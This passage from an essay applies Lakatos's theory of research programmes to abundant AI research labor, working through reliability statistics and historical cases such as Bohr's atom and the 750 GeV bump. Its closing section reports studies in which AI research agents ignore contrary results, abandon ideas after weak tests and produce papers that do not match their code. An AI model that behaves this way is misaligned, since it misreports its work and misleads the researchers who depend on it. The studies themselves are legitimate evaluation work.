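The objection is right about those cases, but they are limited in two ways. First, somebody has to collect the data. UK Biobank recruited about half a million people at 22 centres between 2006 and 2010, and faster analysis would not have shortened the recruitment. Second, existing data provide a fair test only if the analyst decides beforehand what to look for, as Border and colleagues did by registering their plan. An analyst who tries 200 versions of a hypothesis on the same data and keeps the best one has used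 the data to make a repair, and needs different data to test it. The second premise therefore holds in fields that depend on new measurements, but it can fail where large, unused datasets or computations are available.

### Lucky predictions

Lakatos's own standard becomes easier to pass as repairs multiply, because he asked for confirmed predictions only "every now and then". Suppose that a programme's hard core is false, and that each repair makes one novel prediction with a 1% chance of coming true by luck. If the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one of n repairs succeeds is

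1 − 0.99ⁿ

For ten repairs this is about 10%, and for 500 it is over 99%.

To see how this affects the evidence, compare the programme with a good one in which each repair has a 20% chance of producing a confirmed prediction. Suppose a judge knows only that a programme has had at least one success.

| Number of repairs | Chance of a success, bad programme | Chance of a success, good programme | How many times likelier in the good programme |
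|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 89% | 9.3 |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 1.6 |
| 500 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | 1.01 |

With one repair, a success is strong evidence that the programme is good. With 500 it is worth almost nothing.

A judge who sees all 500 results can tell the programmes apart, because the bad one will average 5 successes and the good one 100. But Lakatos told judges to let most refutations pass. That was reasonable when a programme might produce ten repairs in a generation, but when it produces 500, the failures contain most of the information about the programme's quality.

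Lakatos's requirement that repairs follow from the positive heuristic gives some protection against this. But a language model can write a plausible account of how any repair follows from the heuristic, and someone then has to read 500 of these accounts and decide which to believe.

Asking for more precise predictions is a better protection. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because the chance of a lucky success depends on what the theory predicts. For the two-group comparisons that Meehl criticised, it is about one half. If each repair instead predicts a number that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right by luck, 500 repairs together have only a 0.5% chance of producing even one lucky success.

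### What searching does to a single finding

The same thing can happen inside a single study. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, examines how far a reader can trust a statistically significant result. The answer depends on three quantities:

- the prior π, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true;
- the power, which is the chance that a study detects an effect if there is one;
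- the threshold α, which is the chance that a study reports an effect if there is none.

Pollanen calls the power divided by α the leverage, Λ. It measures how much likelier a significant result is when the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, the share of significant results that are true is

reliability = πΛ / (πΛ + 1 − π)

Suppose the prior is 0.10, the power 0.80 and the threshold 0.05, so the leverage is 16. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 are true and 900 are false. The studies produce significant results for 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the false ones, so 80 of the 125 significant results are true and the reliability is 0.64.

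Now suppose that researchers analyse each hypothesis in up to twenty ways and report the first significant result. If the analyses are independent, a false hypothesis produces at least one significant result with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nearly all of the 100 true hypotheses now produce a significant result, but so do about 577 of the false ones. Reliability falls to 100/677, or about 0.15, not much better than the prior of 0.10. With unlimited searching it falls to the prior, and a significant result is no longer evidence for the hypothesis.

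Twenty analyses of the same data usually overlap, so in practice reliability may fall less. It also falls less if researchers publish some of their null results. If they published half of them instead of moving on to the next analysis, Pollanen's formulas imply that reliability would be about 0.51 even with unlimited searching. Registering a single analysis in advance restores it to 0.64.

Larger studies do not solve the problem. Even if they detected every real effect, 100 true results would still be mixed with 45 false ones, and reliability could not rise above 0.69. Easily generated hypotheses can also reduce reliability by lowering the prior. If AI systems propose many more hypotheses and the share that are true falls from 10% to 2%, reliability falls from 0.64 to about 0.25, even without any searching.

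These results apply to fields that reduce each study to "significant" or "not significant". A reader who sees the full data, or the size of the effect and its uncertainty, can learn more. The prior is also hard to know. Pollanen shows that plausible values for psychology before its recent reforms (a prior of 0.10 and power of 0.35) imply that about 36% of findings should replicate, which matches the rate a large replication project found in 2015. But other combinations of prior and power would give a similar figure.

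### When each finding builds on the last

Research programmes build new hypotheses on earlier findings, so errors can accumulate. Pollanen models this with one more quantity, c, the chance that a follow-up hypothesis is true if the finding it builds on is true. If the earlier finding is false, the model treats the follow-up as false too. Let R be the reliability of one generation of findings. The prior for the next generation is then cR, and putting this into the formula for reliability gives

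R_next = cRΛ / (cRΛ + 1 − cR)

Dividing both sides by R shows how much reliability changes from one generation to the next:

R_next / R = cΛ / (1 + cR(Λ − 1))

When leverage is greater than 1, the denominator is greater than 1, so each generation multiplies reliability by less than cΛ. If cΛ is 1 or less, every generation is less reliable than the one before, and reliability falls towards zero. If cΛ is greater than 1, reliability rises from a low starting point (or falls from a high one) until it settles at (cΛ − 1) / (c(Λ − 1)). Pollanen calls cΛ the progress ratio and a programme degenerative if its ratio is 1 or less.

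For candidate genes, Pollanen uses a leverage of 7 and a c of 0.10, so the progress ratio is 0.7. With a starting prior of 0.02, the reliability of successive generations is 0.125, 0.081, 0.054 and 0.037. Pollanen chose these inputs as illustrations, knowing that the field had failed, so they do not independently explain its failure.

Searching can push a healthy programme below the threshold. With a leverage of 16 and a c of 0.2, the progress ratio is 3.2 and reliability settles at about 0.73. Graduate students and AI systems can both easily try five independent analyses of each hypothesis. If they report the first success, the leverage drops to about 4.4 and the ratio to 0.88.

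The progress ratio captures only part of what Lakatos meant by degeneration. Pollanen describes it as the reliability side, and it leaves out stalled theory and after-the-fact repairs. A programme could publish nothing but true findings and still be degenerating, if its theory only explained them afterwards and never predicted one. Lakatos could also count a programme as progressive when most of its bold predictions failed, as long as one occasionally succeeded spectacularly.

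Pollanen's formulas also show how extra labor could help. If a field accepts a claim only after k independent studies have all found it, the leverage becomes Λᵏ. With two studies, a leverage of 16 becomes 256. Of the original 1,000 hypotheses, 64 true ones and about 2 false ones pass both studies, for a reliability of 0.97. But the field misses 36 true hypotheses because they fail at least one study.

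Replication can make even findings that came from a search more reliable. Of the 677 significant results that twenty analyses produced, one registered replication of each would keep about 80 true ones and 29 false ones, raising the share that are true from 0.15 to 0.73. So the effect of abundant labor depends heavily on whether researchers spend it on more analyses or more independent tests. Rerunning an analysis on the same data is not an independent test, however often an AI system does it, and studies that share methods or participants provide less independent evidence than fully separate ones.

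Genome-wide studies raised the leverage mainly by tightening the threshold. With a power of 0.80, their threshold gives a leverage of 16 million, enough to make findings reliable even if only one variant in 100,000 matters.

### How fields judge programmes

The third premise may sound unfair to scientists. Physicists accepted general relativity because it explained Mercury's orbit and correctly predicted the bending of starlight, not because of the number of papers published on it. Experts who read a programme's work closely can usually tell a surprising prediction from an ad hoc adjustment.

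But they can do this only for the papers they have time to read. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied how fields change as they grow, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published 1,000 papers a year, the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed a lot from year to year, with a rank correlation of about 0.25. In fields that published 100,000, the correlation was 0.74. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

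New papers also became less likely to displace old ones. A common measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. By this measure, 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in fields with 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors learn to write that way. They also suggest that when too many new ideas arrive at once, none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

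This was happening before AI systems wrote papers, and it suggests that a large volume of papers tends to protect a field's existing ideas. The evidence is indirect, though. Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes, and we would also expect a stable list of famous papers in a field whose central ideas are correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, describe a related problem that they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers has grown exponentially, but in their view progress has not kept pace. They attribute the gap to incentives that reward publication, and expect AI to widen it by making papers easier to produce. They also argue that science is better than markets at rewarding truth but worse at coping with technological shocks. In earlier work, they counted more than 600 papers affected by errors in the use of machine learning, and many of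 these papers had passed peer review.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

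The researchers then used a second model to place each paper on a map where papers on similar topics are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates on topics with plentiful data, and that a topic's importance and funding had almost no bearing on this. James Evans, a co-author of this study and the one on large fields, warns in the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* that science may settle too early on established paradigms.

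This supports part of the third premise by linking a method that raises output to citations and faster careers. It does not show that failing programmes last longer. A 4.63% narrowing is small, and most of the papers used older forms of machine learning rather than systems that do research themselves. The study also cannot fully separate the effects of AI from differences between the scientists who adopt it and those who do not. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that having several groups work on the same problem may help replication, and Pollanen's formulas imply that a field with unreliable findings needs replication.

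Theoretical computer science has already changed its rules in response to AI-assisted output. STOC, one of its leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. The public list of *STOC 2027 Submissions* contains 1,665. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC committee had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. It noted that submissions to two related conferences had risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000.

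The committee was concerned that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. They probably could not explain the natural next steps, so in Lakatos's terms they would have a result but no positive heuristic.

The new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. STOC allows authors to use AI as long as they disclose any substantive use, but every listed author must be human. Each paper also needs a video, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, in which an author explains the main ideas and how they relate to earlier work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to help with the slides, but a person has to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor.

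More submissions do not by themselves indicate degeneration, because a proof's correctness does not depend on who or what found it. But the number of papers is now a weaker measure of how much thought went into them. The video rule restores some of the effort that papers used to require, since a person has to understand each one well enough to explain it. A similar rule for a research programme would limit the number of repairs to what its human members could understand and defend, though it would not show whether any of the repairs were true.

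## The argument that more labor exposes degeneration sooner

Abundant labor could also shorten the life of a failing programme. If the programme's plan contains only so many good ideas, researchers who use them up quickly will soon find that none are left. In steps, the argument is:

1. A positive heuristic contains a limited stock of promising moves.
2. More labor works through the stock faster.
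3. Labor can also derive risky predictions from each repair, keep a public record of the predictions that fail, and develop rival programmes for comparison.
4. A degenerating programme therefore shows its exhaustion sooner.

Someone can accept this argument and still agree that a repair is always available, because good repairs may run out even if poor ones never do. Degeneration would then become visible once researchers had tried everything their plan suggested and had only improvised patches left.

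### How Bohr's programme ran out

Lakatos's main example of a heuristic running out is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, which lasted from 1913 to about 1925. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a tiny solar system, with electrons circling a nucleus. Under the accepted theory of electromagnetism, circling electrons should radiate away their energy and fall into the nucleus. Bohr ruled this out by stipulating, in the hard core of his programme, that electrons can occupy only certain orbits, do not radiate while they stay in one, and emit light only when they jump to another.

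The comparison with planets supplied the positive heuristic. Like Newton, Bohr began with a model he knew to be false, a single electron in a circular orbit around a fixed nucleus. He planned to let the nucleus move, try elliptical orbits, and later work on larger atoms and molecules.

The first model gave the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists already knew two series of these wavelengths, and experimenters found three more that the model implied, in 1914, 1922 and 1924. But Alfred Fowler had produced another series, apparently from hydrogen, that the model did not allow. Bohr suggested that it came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and predicted that it would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine. It did. Fowler then objected that the wavelengths were slightly off, so Bohr took the next step in his plan and let the nucleus move. With fixed nuclei, the energy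 levels of this kind of helium are exactly 4 times those of hydrogen. With moving nuclei the factor is

4 × (1 + m/M_H) / (1 + m/M_He) ≈ 4.0016

where m is the mass of the electron and M_H and M_He are the masses of the two nuclei, about 1,836m and 7,294m. Fowler accepted the correction.

In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld worked out the elliptical orbits. They added no new energy levels until he also applied Einstein's theory of relativity to the fast-moving electrons. The result explained why some hydrogen lines are actually two lines close together, as Albert Michelson had observed in 1891.

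By the early 1920s the plan was yielding less. For molecules of two atoms, Bohr's theory predicted light at frequencies proportional to (n + 1)² − n², where n is a whole number, which gives the odd multiples 1, 3, 5 and so on of a basic frequency. The observed frequencies were even multiples, so Bohr's followers replaced n² with n(n + 1), which gave the right result, but nothing in the programme explained why. In 1924 Alfred Landé devised a special rule to account for certain pairs of lines in the light from metals such as sodium. A year later Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck explained the same pairs by supposing that electrons spin, although the electron's surface would have had to move faster than light. Lakatos considered this accumulation of repairs the programme's degenerating phase. Louis de Broglie had meanwhile published the first version of a rival, wave mechanics, which soon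 replaced Bohr's programme.

Bohr's programme fits the exposure argument well. It had a plan with foreseeable steps, and many of the best physicists in Europe worked on it and finished it in about twelve years. But some of the late repairs were better than they looked. Quantum mechanics later derived n(n + 1) exactly, and physicists still hold that electrons have spin, though they no longer picture a rotating ball. A judge who took these repairs as signs of exhaustion would have been right about the programme but could easily have dismissed two good clues to its successor.

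### Whether the stock is limited

Lakatos came to doubt the first premise. In the early 1960s he thought a programme has a natural saturation point. By 1970 he used the phrase only ironically, because he saw no way to predict the limits of human imagination. He also thought a creative change in the positive heuristic can revive a degenerating programme. Wolfgang Pauli made such a change to Bohr's programme when he proposed that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. This explained why some expected spectral lines were missing and accounted for much of the periodic table. So at most, a heuristic has a limited stock of moves until someone changes it.

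Physicists have tried to model how topics run out. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) adapts an equation that ecologists use for animal populations. If P is the share of scientists working on a topic and K is the share the topic can support, then

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

where r sets how fast interest spreads. Ecologists usually treat K as constant. In this model it falls in proportion to the number of scientists at work, as if they were eating food that does not grow back, so a topic first spreads and then declines. Ten times as many scientists would use up K ten times as fast, as the second premise requires. But the model does not fit every topic. Research on silicon, on nanowires and on density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials, kept growing with no sign of decline.

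Particle physics may be a current case of a heuristic losing its power. In 2012, experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva discovered the Higgs boson, the last undetected particle in the field's established theory, the Standard Model. Theorists had long proposed ways to extend that theory. The best known is supersymmetry, which gives every known particle a heavier partner. Experiments at the LHC have found none of these partners and have ruled out some kinds up to masses several times that of the Higgs. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, argues that physicists have exhausted the most appealing approaches and are turning to models that are complicated, narrow and ad hoc.

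King thinks they are right to do so. No evidence favours any of the extensions, and a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy might not start until the mid-2070s, so physicists do best to work on ideas that are radically new or that existing machines can test. If King is right, people in a field can tell that they have used up their best ideas decades before they can find out by experiment whether the hard core is false.

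Exhausting a programme's methods can also be misleading, as Prout's programme of whole-number atomic weights shows. By 1870, with unlimited labor, his followers could have tried every chemical method of purifying chlorine and got an atomic weight of about 35.5 each time. The extra work would have made the programme look finished sooner, even though Prout was close to the truth. The missing idea came from outside the programme, from research on radioactivity.

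### What extra labor can speed up

The second premise is most plausible where a programme's difficulties are mathematical. According to Lakatos, Newton's calculations for planets of finite size helped delay the *Principia* by more than ten years. AI systems could probably shorten such a delay. They could do less to speed up a step that depends on an instrument or on another field, as Sommerfeld's depended on relativity. Extra theorists could not have detected the hydrogen series that experimenters found in 1922 and 1924, for example, because those series lie in the infrared and need instruments to detect.

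AI systems can already do part of what the third premise requires. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, a system that starts from a general hypothesis, such as the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. One agent derives a concrete implication and designs an experiment that could count against it, taking earlier results into account. The system then runs the experiment and combines the result with the previous ones, using a method that limits the chance of accepting a false hypothesis even if the system stops as soon as the evidence looks strong enough.

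POPPER measures evidence in favour of a hypothesis. Each experiment tries to refute the assumption that the hypothesis is false, so a hypothesis that does badly is left unsupported rather than refuted. This guards against accepting a false hypothesis, whereas judging a programme requires a limit on the chance of condemning a healthy one, applied to a whole series of theories.

With abundant labor, a field could also develop a rival while its main programme is still doing well. Lakatos considered it a coincidence that de Broglie's theory appeared just as Bohr's programme was failing, and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published in 1914. It is less certain that fields will use extra labor this way, since Hao and colleagues found that research using AI tends to gather around topics with plentiful data.

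### How many tests a verdict takes

A simple model shows how fast a record of predictions could expose a degenerating programme. Suppose researchers register every novel prediction before testing it. Suppose also that half of the predictions come true in a progressive programme, but only a tenth do in a degenerating one.

A failure has a probability of 0.9 in the degenerating programme and 0.5 in the healthy one, so each failure multiplies the odds of degeneration by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each success multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. After f failures and s successes, the strength of the evidence for degeneration is

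1.8ᶠ × 0.2ˢ

Five failures in a row give a ratio of 18.9 to 1, and six give 34 to 1. If one prediction succeeds, it takes eight failures to pass 20 to 1.

Logarithms give the average. Each failure adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, and each success subtracts ln 5, or 1.61. In a degenerating programme, the average gain per test is therefore

0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 ≈ 0.37

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so reaching it takes about 3.0/0.37 ≈ 8 tests. The exact average is closer to nine because the ratio moves in jumps and usually overshoots 20. A field that runs two tests a year needs about four years, while one that runs twenty needs about five months.

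The judge may look at the record after every test and stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20. A healthy programme has less than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching that ratio, however long the testing goes on. The ratio describes only the evidence, so someone who initially thought the programme was ten times as likely to be healthy as degenerating would end up with odds of only 2 to 1 that it is degenerating.

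This calculation does not depend on the number of repairs. If AI systems write ten times as many but the field still runs two tests a year, the verdict still takes four years.

The result is sensitive to the two success rates:

| Predictions that succeed, healthy programme | Predictions that succeed, degenerating programme | Tests needed, on average | Time at 2 tests a year | Time at 20 tests a year |
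|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8 | 4 years | 5 months |
| 20% | 1% | 17 | 8 years | 10 months |
| 50% | 30% | 36 | 18 years | 22 months |

The second row uses the rates from the earlier example of lucky predictions. The third row describes a programme only somewhat worse than a healthy one. A field with few tests might take most of a career to notice the difference.

The model also assumes the tests are independent. If an AI system derives ten predictions that all depend on the same faulty assumption about an instrument, they will tend to fail together and should count as little more than one. The model also assumes all predictions are equally risky, but a programme's supporters could keep up its success rate by registering only safe predictions, such as that the next swan will be white. Finally, the model assumes the success rate stays the same, whereas Lakatos thought a degenerating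 programme could recover.

Selective reporting does the most damage. Suppose a degenerating programme makes 100 predictions, of which 10 succeed and 90 fail. If its researchers publish all the successes and half of the failures, reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it takes about 29 tests instead of eight. If they publish fewer than about three failures in ten, the record will on average favour the programme. If they publish only 10 of the 90 failures, readers will see ten successes and ten failures, as they would expect from a healthy programme. More tests would then make readers more confident that the programme is healthy. Pollanen's formulas led to a similar warning about unpublished null results.

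An AI system can log every failure with almost no effort, which should make complete records easier to keep. But it can also try out thousands of predictions in private before anyone registers one. The register has to record predictions before anyone knows the results, including those that researchers later lose interest in.

### The 750 GeV bump

In 2015 and 2016, particle physicists produced hundreds of papers about a result that one more round of data would settle. On 15 December 2015, the teams running ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest general-purpose detectors, presented their first results from collisions at a new, higher energy. Both had seen slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a combined energy of around 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The extra pairs could have come from an unknown particle six times as heavy as the Higgs boson. The excess was only about 25 events (Mättig,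 2022, *Classifying exploratory experimentation*).

ATLAS's *High-mass di-photon resonances* (2016) gives two measures of how surprising its excess was. At the mass where it appeared, chance alone would produce an excess at least as large about once in 10,000 times (3.9 sigma). But the team had searched a wide range of masses and widths, and the probability of such a fluctuation somewhere in that range was about 1 in 50. Searching the range therefore made a false alarm about 200 times more likely. The excess in CMS was weaker, at 2.6 sigma.

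The bump was especially attractive because the measurement was simple. Physicists had first seen the Higgs boson as a bump in the same kind of plot. In March 2016 both teams presented updated analyses that slightly strengthened the case. The next month *Physical Review Letters* published four of theorists' many explanations. Physics World reported that one involved a lesser-known version of supersymmetry, another a new kind of strong nuclear force, a third a particle like the Higgs, and the fourth the decay of other very heavy particles.

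Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016) notes that some physicists had urged caution from the start, stressing the weaker measure of significance. CMS then reported no excess of photons paired with Z bosons, which the supposed particle should also have produced.

On 5 August 2016 the teams presented new results at a conference in Chicago, based on about four times as much data as in 2015. Neither found a significant excess at 750 GeV. A real particle would have pushed the significance above 4 sigma, according to Matthew Buckley, a theorist quoted by Physics Today. ATLAS concluded that the original bump had probably been a chance fluctuation. By then, theorists had posted some 500 papers to explain it (Commissariat, 2016, *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*), or about two a day for nearly eight months.

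Physicists call this kind of rush "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modelled it while it was happening. The model treats the number of papers on each day as random around an average that falls over time, because people lose interest and run out of unexplored ideas. In one version, the average on day t is a/t, so the expected total after T days is

a(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

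This sum grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. In the other version, the average falls exponentially and the sum approaches a limit, as it would if the stock of ideas were fixed. With two adjustable numbers, each version fitted nine episodes reasonably well, including the rush to explain a false report in 2011 that neutrinos travel faster than light.

The version with a ceiling usually fitted the complete records better, but it forecast worse. When Backović gave it only the early part of a record, its estimated ceiling tended to be just above the number of papers so far. From the first 50 days of the 750 GeV episode, the version without a ceiling predicted 271 papers by 1 June and 304 by 1 September, give or take about 34. The reported total was about 500. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting, and the March update may have revived interest. In any case, the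 slowdown in the first weeks was a poor guide to how many papers would follow. A shortage of ideas and a shortage of interest also look the same in the model, so it offers only weak support for the exposure argument's first premise.

The papers look more like exploration than degeneration. No existing model had predicted a bump with these properties. Mättig describes how theorists first listed what the data contained and what was missing, such as extra electrons or jets of particles. They next used very general principles to work out what properties a new particle could have, and then assembled models, often from parts of several older ones. Some of these models suggested further searches and so met Lakatos's first condition, but they failed the second because the particle did not exist.

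A physicist's blog post, *After the hangover* (2016), defends the theorists. Physicists had been looking for a clue to physics beyond the Standard Model for 30 years, the signal was unusually clean, and it was "trivial to write down a model fitting the data". One reader replied that this ease was the problem, because theorists had mostly revived their favourite old ideas. Another pointed out that everyone knew better data would arrive within months, so science would have lost nothing by waiting.

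The first reply is the more serious in Lakatos's terms. If theorists can adjust supersymmetry to include the bump and return to the earlier versions when the bump disappears, they learn little about the theory's hard core from either result. An episode like this could therefore show how little a programme rules out. But one episode is too short to show that a programme is degenerating, and these papers came from several programmes.

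The date of the answer depended on how fast the LHC could produce collisions and how fast the teams could analyse them, so the 500 papers did not bring it forward. AI systems might have helped with the analysis, but writing 50,000 theory papers instead of 500 would not have changed the date.

### The ratio of tests to repairs

Whether extra labor hides or exposes degeneration depends mainly on the ratio of a field's testing capacity to the number of repairs it produces. Suppose a field makes two repairs and runs two independent tests a year. If automation multiplies both by ten, researchers can still test every repair, and a verdict that took four years takes about five months. If automation multiplies only the repairs, nine out of ten go untested. The verdict still takes four years, and in the meantime the programme's supporters can always point to a newer version that nobody has refuted.

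Both effects can occur together. If tests rise from two to four a year while repairs rise from two to 200 a year, a judge with a complete register will reach a verdict in two years instead of four. But researchers will have tested at most 2% of the repairs, so someone who reads only the field's papers may find the programme harder to judge than before.

| Field | What counts as a test | What happens to the ratio as AI labor grows | Likely effect on a degenerating programme |
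|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof, a counterexample or a calculation | Stays high where computers can do the checking | Exposed sooner |
| Software | Running the program on new tasks | Stays high if computing power and new tasks keep up | Exposed sooner, unless developers reuse the same tasks |
| Laboratory biology | Experiments on cells, animals or patients | Falls, except for procedures that robots can repeat | Mixed, with more risk of hiding |
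| Cosmology | New observations of the sky | Falls steeply once researchers have used the existing data | Hidden, or impossible to judge |

Mathematics has the highest ratio because a computer can check a formal proof soon after someone writes it. A mathematical programme's predictions are conjectures, and one counterexample can refute a conjecture for good. Some cases are still unclear, because failing to prove a conjecture is not evidence that it is false, and a programme can keep proving theorems that lead to no further results.

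In software, the number of tests can look larger than it is. If developers adjust a program after every run on the same 1,000 tasks, later runs on those tasks are no longer independent tests. Developers have to keep supplying new tasks to test the program independently, and in some areas people still have to write them.

In biology, whether more labor exposes degeneration sooner depends on the kind of experiment. A robot may be able to test hundreds of predictions about yeast in the time a clinic takes to enroll its first patient. Stored data can also allow many tests quickly, as UK Biobank's did for candidate genes, but only once for each hypothesis.

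Cosmologists have one universe to observe and wait years for each major new instrument. Their standard model explains the motions of galaxies partly by assuming large amounts of unseen dark matter. A rival called MOND instead changes the laws of motion at very low accelerations. *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* applies Lakatos's criteria and finds that MOND lacks the heuristic power of a genuine research programme. *Cosmology and Convention* (2017) applies them to the standard model and concludes that it clearly fails to be progressive. More papers on either side will not settle the dispute unless they lead to new observations, or to predictions that existing data can test.

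Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category for programmes that nobody can currently test. A programme is stagnant, as opposed to degenerating, if it meets four conditions:

- Its researchers themselves regard the long lack of empirical progress as a problem.
- No rival is making progress.
- Outside limits, such as the cost of experiments, prevent the tests.
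- The work is still too important to abandon.

The category keeps a programme from being judged degenerating merely because it lacks confirmed predictions, when that lack is not its researchers' fault. It could also protect a bad programme for a very long time. For the fourth condition, Branahl looks to signs such as continued funding and many active researchers. Automated labor could make a stagnant programme look very active, so the amount of work would no longer be a good sign that people still think the programme matters.

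## What AI research agents do when a hypothesis fails

A field learns nothing from an extra test if the researchers who ran it ignore the result. AI agents now run many tests and decide what to do about the results, so their response to failed predictions partly determines how soon abundant labor exposes a failing programme. Several groups studied this response in 2026, mostly by reading the records agents leave as they work.

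### Agents that ignore their own results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, reports more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four domains the route to the answer was well defined, as in setting up a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others the agent had to form and test hypotheses to work out a molecule's structure from its spectra, identify the metal ions in a solution, or infer the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, fell in between.

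They tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have appeared since. Each model ran in two kinds of scaffold, which is the software that passes a model's requests to its tools and returns the results.

To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers sampled their written records, called traces, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn each one into a graph. Each point is one of six kinds of step: stating a hypothesis, testing a prediction, gathering evidence, justifying a conclusion, updating a belief, or committing to a hypothesis. Lines connect steps that depend on each other. If an agent tests a hypothesis, gets a contrary result and changes the hypothesis, the graph contains a loop. If it uses one tool after another without referring back, the graph is a single chain. The researchers then counted how many graphs contained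 particular patterns.

| What the agent did | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis and did not test it | 53% |
| Revised a belief after a result refuted it | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

An agent would show the second pattern if it suspected silver ions, added chloride, saw no white solid, and reported silver anyway. The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored at least one result, not the share of all results they ignored.

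Some of this is harmless. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces in the domains with a well-defined route, where they did best, compared with 60% in the domains that required hypotheses. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct may have nothing to update, and the graphs include only what an agent wrote down. Without a count from human chemists doing the same tasks, we also can't easily judge how low 26% is. Human researchers also kept the candidate-gene programme going through many failed replications.

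Ignoring a contrary result is different from the tenacity Lakatos defended. An agent that gets such a result and carries on as before has changed nothing in the protective belt, so it has not made even an ad hoc repair.

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines whether an agent completes its task. The model's reasoning ability, measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation their statistical analysis explained, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%. They concluded that better scaffolds alone will not fix agents' reasoning. As a further check, they gave agents a head start by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in the machine-learning tasks, but agents identifying ions and molecules improved only when given nearly the whole run.

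The 1.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the agent called its tools. Neither was designed to make the agent keep track of its hypotheses.

### Newer agents that give up too soon

Stronger models have also shown the opposite fault, dropping good ideas after weak tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

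One question was how to detect a change in the character of the data going into a model for analysing tables. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it could have designed a better test or looked for a seventh approach, but it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. On the other question, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods but stopped after five hours, having tried one.

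Lakatos would have thought these rejections premature and disliked the repairs that followed. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, so each version predicted less than the one before, whereas Lakatos's first condition requires it to predict more.

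Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not just report that it had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which may have influenced how they read the logs. But when they repeated the first project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the failures recurred.

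*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on a wider range of problems. Scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each had to meet to succeed. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched any agent that stopped with unfinished work, up to five times. None of the 135 papers the agents produced met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper did not match its code.

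A single unmet condition was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, satisfied 98% of the integrity conditions and 84% of the others, and 11 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check.

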